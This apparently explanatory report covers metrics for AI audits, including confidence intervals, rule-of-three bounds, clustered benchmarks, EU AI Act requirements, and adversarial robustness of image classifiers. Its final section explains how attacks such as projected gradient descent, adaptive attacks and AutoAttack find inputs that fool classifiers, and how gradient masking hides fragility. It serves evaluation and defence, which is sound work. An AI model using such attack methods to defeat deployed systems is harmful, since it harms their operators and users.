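# Metrics for Robustness, Privacy Leakage and Reliability in Audits of Machine Learning Systems

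## What an AI audit measures and what the rules ask for

An AI audit is a structured judgement, against stated criteria, of whether the available evidence supports a claim about an AI system. Companies audit their own systems, regulators and customers bring in outside firms, and academics sometimes audit a product without its maker's help. Much of the evidence auditors receive is numerical. Some numbers describe robustness, a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. Others describe privacy leakage (how much a model reveals about its training records) or reliability (whether a service responds when people need it and gives consistent results).

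### Claims, indicators and thresholds

An audit starts from a claim that a named system will behave in a stated way under stated conditions. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category, will keep a specified minimum accuracy when Gaussian noise of a stated severity affects the test images. Gaussian noise is random variation in each pixel, with small changes common and large ones rare, similar to the grain in a photograph taken in poor light.

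The rules leave the figures open. Suppose a provider claims that version 3 of its classifier is at least 90% accurate at a given noise level. The auditor takes 10,000 pictures with known labels, adds the noise, runs the classifier and counts 9,130 correct answers. The resulting accuracy, 91.3%, is the indicator, a number reported as evidence for or against the claim. The 90% is the acceptance threshold, the value the indicator must reach for the auditor to accept the claim. Because the 10,000 pictures are only a sample, the result also needs a margin of uncertainty, usually a confidence interval. Once the classifier is in use, its operator may also set an alert threshold, such as 92%. If accuracy falls below that value, someone must investigate, even if nobody has broken a rule.

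Even when a test result is above the threshold, the auditor still has to ask whether the test pictures resemble those that customers will submit, whether the noise resembles what their cameras produce, and whether the tested version is the one on sale. Robustness is also specific to the conditions tested, as Owotogbe and colleagues stress. A pass under noise is no evidence of how the classifier handles fog, blur, a change in lighting, or pictures that an attacker has altered on purpose. A claim about attacks needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can do and wants. An auditor can neither confirm nor reject the statement "our classifier is robust" because it includes no condition or threshold.

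Tying evidence so closely to conditions creates two further problems. Developers choose different datasets, noise levels and thresholds, which makes their results hard to compare. Evidence also becomes outdated as providers update models and incoming data drift away from the test set. Owotogbe and colleagues drew up 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of their ratings. This shows that they find the requirements sensible, but the researchers have yet to evaluate how well the requirements work in a real audit.

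### The model and the system around it

The word "system" needs care in a claim because a system includes more than a model. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The system also includes the data pipelines that feed the model, the interface, the servers, any other software it depends on and, on a broad view, the people who act on its results.

Auditors often fail to distinguish between a model and the system it is part of. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept 58 that treat the integration of components, systems and surroundings as central. Even among these, many measured a model and presented the score as the performance of a system. For example, DeGrave and colleagues (2025) claimed to audit systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, but reported only model-level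 measures such as sensitivity, the share of real melanomas that the model detects. For the wider field, Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues, in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

Several things can go wrong between a good model score and a good outcome. Davis and colleagues give hypothetical cases from medicine:

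- A software link that carries patient records to a diagnostic model may introduce formatting errors.
- Physicians may fit the model's recommendations into their triage of patients in ways that the developers did not expect.
- A language model may summarise patient records for a second system that predicts clinical risk, and pass its mistakes along.

A model-level test on clean data would catch none of these. Such tests can also miss reliability risks. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm that lost its access to Anthropic's Claude models without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was an online form. No accuracy score for Claude could have revealed that dependency. Practitioners surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues found this kind of risk missing from the original 43 requirements, and the researchers added a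 44th on external components and supply chains.

Model-level measurements are still useful because they take relatively few resources to produce and are easy to repeat, and a claim may legitimately concern a model alone. But it is a mistake to draw conclusions about the whole system from them. Aerospace, where audits of integration go back to the 1960s, has a workable rule that evidence must come from the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft.

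### What an auditor can reach

The indicators available to an auditor depend on access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access.

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to the system and observe the outputs. This is enough to measure accuracy under noise, count how often a set of attacks succeeds, check whether the result changes when a task is repeated, and record failed or slow responses. It also tests the product much as a user would use it. However, the auditor has to search for successful attacks by trial and error, so a low success rate may reflect a poor search.

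White-box access also lets an auditor see the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the intermediate results it computes for each input). With the weights, the auditor can calculate which small change to a picture would push the classifier hardest towards a wrong answer. The model's accuracy under such an attack is usually a better guide to the worst case than its accuracy under changes found by guessing.

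Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results. Privacy measurement depends heavily on this access, because scoring an attack that guesses whether a record was in the training data usually requires the developer's own list of training records. Operating logs are similarly important for measuring reliability, since an outsider who queries a service occasionally will miss most short outages. An auditor may receive documents and data without the weights, or the weights without the data, so an audit report should state which kinds of access the auditor used for each number.

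### True and false positive rates

Many of these indicators come from tests that sort items into two groups. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that a test flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-cases that it flags by mistake. Sensitivity, the measure used in the melanoma audit, is the medical name for the TPR. The table gives invented results for a classifier that examined 1,000 skin lesions.

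| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless mole | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The TPR is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The FPR is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Each rate uses the total of its own row as the denominator. Readers often confuse the FPR with the share of alarms that are false, which here is 45 of the classifier's 125 alarms, or 36%.

That share depends on how common the disease is. If a clinic uses the same classifier on 100,000 lesions, of which only 100 are melanomas, then with the same error rates it flags 80 melanomas and 4,995 harmless moles. More than 98% of its alarms are false, so a doctor can rely on them much less.

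Neither rate means much alone, because a classifier that flags every lesion has a TPR of 100% and one that flags nothing has an FPR of zero. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the cut-off above which a case is flagged. Lowering the cut-off tends to raise both rates. Overall accuracy can also mislead. It is 93.5% in the table, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%. The same arithmetic applies to privacy tests, where the "cases" are records that the developers used in training.

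### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its main testing requirements to high-risk AI systems. These are systems with uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Two of the Act's articles relate most directly to measurement.

Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system. Providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose, according to the July 2026 consolidated text in the European Commission's online edition of *Article 9*. Because the thresholds must be defined in advance, providers cannot choose them after seeing the results. The article does not define "probabilistic", but it most naturally means a rate or a probability,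 such as a maximum share of errors, which fits systems that will sometimes be wrong. The article also requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", but gives no figure for that either.

*Article 15*, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It addresses each kind of metric that auditors receive. It covers reliability by calling for resilience against errors and faults, possibly through backup systems. It also names adversarial examples, which are inputs that attackers design to make a model fail, and confidentiality attacks, which concern privacy leakage. The instructions for use must declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics, but the article doesn't require the same for robustness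 or resistance to attack. The choice of metric also matters, because a program that never flags a melanoma is still 90% accurate when 10% of cases are melanomas.

What counts as "appropriate" depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to Recital 74, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy, a maximum attack success rate or a required uptime. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and European standards bodies are drafting harmonised standards to supply the technical detail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. A provider that breaches its obligations can still be fined up to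 €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower of the two is the maximum.

In practice, then, the provider picks the metric, sets the threshold and argues that both suit the system's purpose. An auditor has to assess that argument as well as check whether the result meets the threshold, because the provider can make the test easy to pass.

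The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties on most high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, citing the late arrival of standards among its reasons. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

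The amending regulation does not change the wording of Articles 9 and 15, but it changes what may count as evidence. A high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets the relevant conditions in that act will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This does not extend to the accuracy and robustness requirements. The regulation also strengthens the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, which may order companies to give access to the systems it supervises and may appoint independent auditors for them. The AI Act's duties to report serious incidents are separate from these testing rules.

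### Voluntary commitments in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under "Measure", an organisation selects metrics for the most significant risks it has identified, tests its systems for qualities such as reliability, security and privacy, tracks the risks over time and checks whether its measurements are working. It should also document the risks it cannot or will not measure, which scores alone would not show. The framework does not set a passing score.

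On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers frontier models, the most capable ones. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies are to run internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team is to check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess them again. An independent board committee is to oversee the whole arrangement. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

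In December, the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They also committed to setting minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. Because these standards are internal, the first auditors under the accord will probably face the same difficulty as an auditor under the AI Act, who has to judge the company's threshold as well as its result.

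## How much a measured rate can prove

A provider that tests a classifier on 500 pictures usually wants to know how well it will classify the many more that customers will submit. A different sample of 500 would probably give a slightly different score, so the score is only an estimate of the true rate, which is the rate the system would reach over all the cases that the claim covers. Before comparing the score with a threshold, an auditor needs to know how far it could be from the true rate.

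### Confidence intervals

Suppose the acceptance threshold is 95% and the classifier gets 480 of the 500 pictures right, a score of 96%. The score is above the threshold, but a classifier with a true accuracy of 94.5%, which is below it, would still get 480 or more right in about 8% of such tests.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If auditors drew many samples and computed the usual 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread the 95% as the probability that one particular interval contains the true rate.

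For a share of successes, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.96 and n = 500, the part before the ± sign is 0.9638, the part after it is 0.0176, and the divisor is 1.0077. The interval is 0.9565 ± 0.0175, or about 93.9% to 97.4%.

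The measured score meets the 95% target, but this range includes values below 95%, so neither the provider nor the auditor has shown whether the true accuracy does. The whole interval would be above 95% if the classifier got 485 of 500 pictures right, or scored the same 96% on about 1,830 pictures. The earlier example of 9,130 correct answers out of 10,000 gives an interval of 90.7% to 91.8%, which is entirely above its 90% threshold.

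Auditors who set an acceptance threshold should therefore specify whether the score or the lower end of the interval has to reach it. Article 9 of the EU AI Act does not specify which. Requiring the lower end to reach the threshold protects users better, but good systems will often fail if the test is small. A classifier with a true accuracy of 96% would pass in only about 15% of tests on 500 pictures.

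*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to compute error bars for language model evaluations, where they were still uncommon. Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen set of possible questions, and recommends reporting the number of questions and a standard error next to each score. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a share of successes p̂ on n questions, this is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). The interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell-shaped curve.

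The approximation can be poor when the test is small. If a model answers 20 questions out of 20 correctly, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones, which combine the data with a prior assumption about how likely each accuracy is.

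Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple formula is usually adequate when its assumptions hold, but they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, perform no worse on large tests, and spare evaluators from guessing how large a test must be for the simple formula to work. For a result of 480 out of 500, the choice hardly matters, since the simple formula gives an interval of 94.3% to 97.7% and leads to the same verdict.

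### The rule of three

Tests for rare harms often end without a single failure. To see what such a result can prove, suppose that a system fails each independent test with probability p. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 tests produce no failures, the failure rate is probably no higher than about 1%. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 tests without a failure. The rule applies only when no test fails. A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%.

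For very rare harms, the amount of testing required quickly becomes impractical. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the same calculation, the cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a fatality, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. At a 50% confidence level, which the car industry sometimes uses for vehicle components, the distance falls to about 64 million miles.

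Estimating the fatality rate takes even more driving than putting a ceiling on it. To measure it to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² is 96. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The rate for human drivers has barely changed since. It was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

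The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but it does not complete their test, which requires a record free of deaths. Waymo's published comparison also counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together. These are much more common than fatal crashes alone, so the data can support a conclusion about the combined rate. Waymo had 0.01 such crashes per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas.

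The figures for individual cities show why the number of miles matters. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in these crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either. In Los Angeles it drove 67.1 million miles, so the rule of three puts its rate below about 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, so the bound is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. A fleet with the human rate would average about two such crashes over that distance, but would have none about 15% of the time.

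### Related test items

The Wilson interval and the rule of three require independent test items. Many AI tests contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage of text. If a model misunderstands the passage, it will probably get several of them wrong together, so each extra question adds less information than a question about a new passage would. On DROP, a reading test with this structure, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large once the calculation allowed for the grouping.

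In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying how many templates they came from.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score, in percentage points | Share of "95%" intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
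| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, because the formula uses only the score and the number of problems. With ten templates, they missed the true score about half the time.

The standard correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74. With ten problems per template, the design effect is 7.66, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The interval must be 2.77 times as wide, which is the square root of 7.66. After this correction, Qiu's intervals for the sets with several problems per template contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. The correction worked less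 well for a score that allowed 16 attempts at each problem, where that figure was as low as 76%.

Grouping does not always matter this much. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, takes its 500 tasks from 12 code repositories, and results within a repository were only weakly correlated. But 40 tasks from two repositories were still only about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random. Qiu estimated ρ from earlier results because a test with very few groups reveals little about how much groups differ. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, a method that relied on the test's own data produced intervals that never contained the true score. An auditor should therefore ask how many independent sources the items came from, as well as how many items there were.

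### Repeated runs and the choice of target

Running the same task several times creates another kind of group. Suppose the 480 successes out of 500 came from 100 tasks, each run five times. If the system always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the repeats add no information, and the right interval is that for 96 out of 100, about 90.2% to 98.4%. Most systems fall between that case and fully independent runs. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each task, then computing the standard error across those averages.

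Repeated runs are still useful because they reduce the uncertainty that comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. In a worked example in which question difficulty is evenly spread, Miller calculates that two runs per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions and only more questions will reduce it.

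Whether that remaining uncertainty matters depends on the claim. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. A claim that a system will be accurate for its customers concerns the wider set, so its interval must allow for the choice of questions. An interval for benchmark accuracy can be narrower. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

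The NIST researchers also analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks with generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This often gave narrower intervals than averaging did, but it required more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. NIST advises evaluators to state which accuracy they are reporting and what they have assumed. Its separate draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until 31 March 2026.

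Related results can also help an auditor judge whether an update has made a system better or worse. If both versions take the same test, comparing them question by question cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. In an invented example, Miller compares two models on 5,000 mathematics questions and 164 coding questions. One model's lead of 2.5 points in mathematics is statistically significant, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points. The other model's lead of 3.1 points in coding is not, because the interval runs from 1.0 point behind to 7.2 points ahead.

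### Unrepresentative samples

A confidence interval describes only the population that the sample represents. In Qiu's experiments on SWE-bench Verified, choosing repositories with equal probability and then sampling tasks from each gave an average score 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks. This method gives tasks in small repositories more weight than they have in the full set. Sampling more tasks the same way would narrow the interval but not necessarily move it closer to the full-set score.

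Waymo's driving data has similar limits. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snowfall. Its human benchmark comes from the same areas and excludes freeways, so the comparison is fairer, but it still does not cover snow or freeways. Security tests have a more basic problem, because attackers search for inputs that fail instead of choosing them at random.

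### Many indicators at once

A 5% chance of a false alarm is tolerable for one indicator, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of indicators. If an auditor checks 20 independent indicators on a system with nothing wrong, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Breaking results down by city or language has a similar effect, and also leaves less data for each figure. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million miles was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was relatively small. The Austin figure is a reason to collect more data, but weak evidence that the cars drive worse there.

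The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of indicators, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With 20 indicators, each may raise a false alarm only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of any false alarm falls to just under 5%. But the auditor will then miss more real problems.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. The auditor ranks the results from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing were wrong. With 20 indicators, the limit is 0.25% for the smallest p-value, 0.5% for the next, and so on up to 5%. The auditor finds the last result in the ranking that is within its limit, then flags it and every result ranked before it. For independent indicators, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5% or less.

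*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies this procedure to its main comparisons of AI systems and labels its remaining analyses exploratory. An auditor needs to know the total number of comparisons, including unreported ones, because a provider that reports only the best of several tests is more likely to show a favorable result by chance.

### Sampling error and invalid measurement

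More tests reduce sampling error, the chance difference between a sample's result and the true rate. Quadrupling the number of independent tests roughly halves the width of the confidence interval. A score of 96% has an interval of roughly 95.0% to 96.8% with 2,000 pictures, and about 95.8% to 96.2% with 50,000.

More tests do not fix an invalid measurement, one that measures something other than what the claim describes. If test questions leak into a model's training data, for example, the score partly reflects memory. A test with 50,000 leaked questions would give a very narrow interval around the wrong number. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see, partly to avoid this problem.

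Mismatched definitions can be similarly misleading. Waymo counts each of its vehicles that is in a crash, whereas public statistics often count a collision between two cars as one crash. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An auditor who compared a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make an average fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as human drivers. Data from more miles of driving would not correct this error, and would make the wrong result look more certain.

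Missing records also create bias. Police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for all injury crashes. It does not adjust its benchmarks for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, and it has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. To correct errors like these, an auditor has to examine the definitions, the records and the test items. NIST notes that statistical models' estimates of question difficulty can point to test items that may be faulty.

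## Robust accuracy of classifiers

A classifier's accuracy on a random sample of pictures is a poor guide to its security, because attackers look for inputs that it gets wrong. The standard measure of performance under attack is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right however an attacker changes each one within set limits.

### The definition

Let f be the classifier, xᵢ one of n test inputs, yᵢ its correct label, and δ a change that the attacker adds to the input. Then

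robust accuracy at ε = (number of inputs for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) ÷ n.

Here ε is the largest permitted size of the change. It is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy, which describes how much one person's data can affect a trained model.

The bars around δ denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. Each pixel in a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, usually from 0 to 255. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any value, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. Under the ℓ2 norm, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a large change to a few values or a small change to many. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes.

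Robust accuracy is hard to measure because a classifier's prediction must be correct for every δ. CIFAR-10, the most common test set in this field, has 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image has 3,072 colour values. At a limit of 8/255, each colour value can take up to 17 integer values, so one image has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, which is too many to test.

### Projected gradient descent

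Testers instead search for a version that the classifier gets wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described this search as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the permitted change that gives the highest loss, a number that rises as the classifier assigns a lower probability to the correct label. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), is still the basis of most tests. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each step is

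xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ).

In words, the tester's program does the following:

1. It starts from a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. It computes the gradient ∇L, which shows for each colour value whether an increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. It moves every value by a small step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It pulls back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the valid range. This is the projection, Proj.
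5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, often 100 times, and then starts again from other random points.

Suppose a colour value is 120 in the original picture, ε is 8 and α is 2. If the random start is 123 and the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 125 and then 127. The next move would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128.

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked pictures with their correct labels. Their CIFAR-10 model was 46% accurate under attack. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures, the final losses were very similar, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. But they could not rule out that a few isolated versions of the pictures had a much higher loss.

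### Upper and lower bounds

In a hypothetical example, a tester evaluates a classifier on 1,000 images and allows ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. The classifier gets 940 right without an attack, 620 after a weak attack and 540 after a strong one. For 410 images, the tester also has a certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted change can make the classifier wrong.

Each picture that an attack turns into a mistake is a definite failure, because the tester has the altered version. If the attack fails, the classifier may be robust on that picture, or the attack may have missed a version that works. The attack result is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, here 54%. The certificates give a lower bound of 41%, since proof methods often fail to certify pictures on which the classifier is robust. It is unknown whether the classifier is robust on the remaining 130 pictures, where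 the attack failed but there is no certificate.

The weak attack's 62% is also a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, so a provider that ran only this attack could report it truthfully. A reader could not tell from that figure that a better attack lowers it by 8 points.

These bounds apply to the 1,000 test pictures. For the larger set of pictures they represent, the Wilson intervals widen the range to about 38% to 57%. The attack success rate depends on which pictures are counted. The strong attack succeeded on 400 of the 940 pictures that the classifier had got right, a rate of 42.6%. If the tester instead counts all 460 wrong answers out of 1,000, the rate is 46%.

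### Gradient masking

PGD works only if the gradient points towards mistakes. Some classifiers have gradients that are close to zero, random or misleading, so PGD finds few mistakes even when many exist. This problem, called gradient masking, makes a fragile classifier look robust.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 model on which PGD was ineffective because of rounding. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. In this model, the scores were so far apart that the computer rounded almost every part of the gradient to zero. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number made PGD effective again without changing any of the model's decisions.

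Masking was common in published work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They defeated six of these completely and one partially, with a different technique for each cause:

- Some defences include an operation with no usable gradient. The attackers ran the real operation forwards but used a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient.
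- Other defences alter the picture or the network at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws.
- A third group processes the picture repeatedly until the gradient vanishes or explodes. Here the attackers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables.

Adversarial training held up better. The model that Mądry and colleagues had trained still had an accuracy of 47% in these tests.

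Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that an auditor can check:

- An attack with one step works better than an attack with many.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- The classifier still gets some pictures right when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random guessing finds mistakes that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

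A classifier can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients.

The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the particular defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test, up from about a third in 2018. Even so, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen defences it examined. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in tests of language model defences, which the next section covers.

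An auditor should ask who designed the adaptive attack and how much effort they put into it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate this work. That conclusion may be out of date. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark that measures whether language models can break image defences by themselves.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that leaves the tester few choices to get wrong. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings.

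| Attack | How it searches | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls | Avoids a badly chosen step size |
| APGD-T | The same search, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a different loss | Still works if the model's scores are very large |
| FAB-T | Looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class | Searches in a different way from PGD |
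| Square | Tries random square patches and keeps those that help | Needs no gradient |

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier gets it right under all four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 classifiers.

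Combining attacks matters because one attack can fail where another succeeds. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports an ordinary accuracy of 95.0% for a face classifier with a privacy defence called MID. At an ε of 0.031 (about 8/255), accuracy was 88.8% under Square alone, 0.9% under APGD-CE and 0% under the four attacks together. An auditor with only black-box access could easily have reported the 88.8% from Square.

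An attack's strength also depends on the software library that implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best results of any tested attack across a range of ε. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Small differences between implementations, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss, often caused such gaps.

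Testers may also change AutoAttack itself. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB and uses a quarter of the test images, which gives scores about half a point higher than those on the public leaderboard. Croce and Hein present even the full version as a minimum test for new defences.

### RobustBench and the current record

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its best-known list covers CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust of the 98 models on that list has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) of 93.6%.

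That record comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). They took an adversarially trained model with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and added an operation that replaces internal values close to their average with that average. This removes many of the small internal changes that an attack causes. The operation also masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge.

MeanSparse's designers therefore developed an adaptive attack and tried it on a smaller network. It lowered the network's accuracy from 53.89% under ordinary PGD to 53.56%, still above the 51.56% without MeanSparse. This is evidence that the improvement is real, but the defence's own designers ran the test, and they used a different network. The 75.28% is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

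Two other results are close to the record. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a robust accuracy of 74.97% and a clean accuracy of 95.76%. With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval for the record is about 74.4% to 76.1%, so the difference in robust accuracy may be due to chance. Wu's model makes about a third fewer mistakes on unaltered images than the record-holding model.

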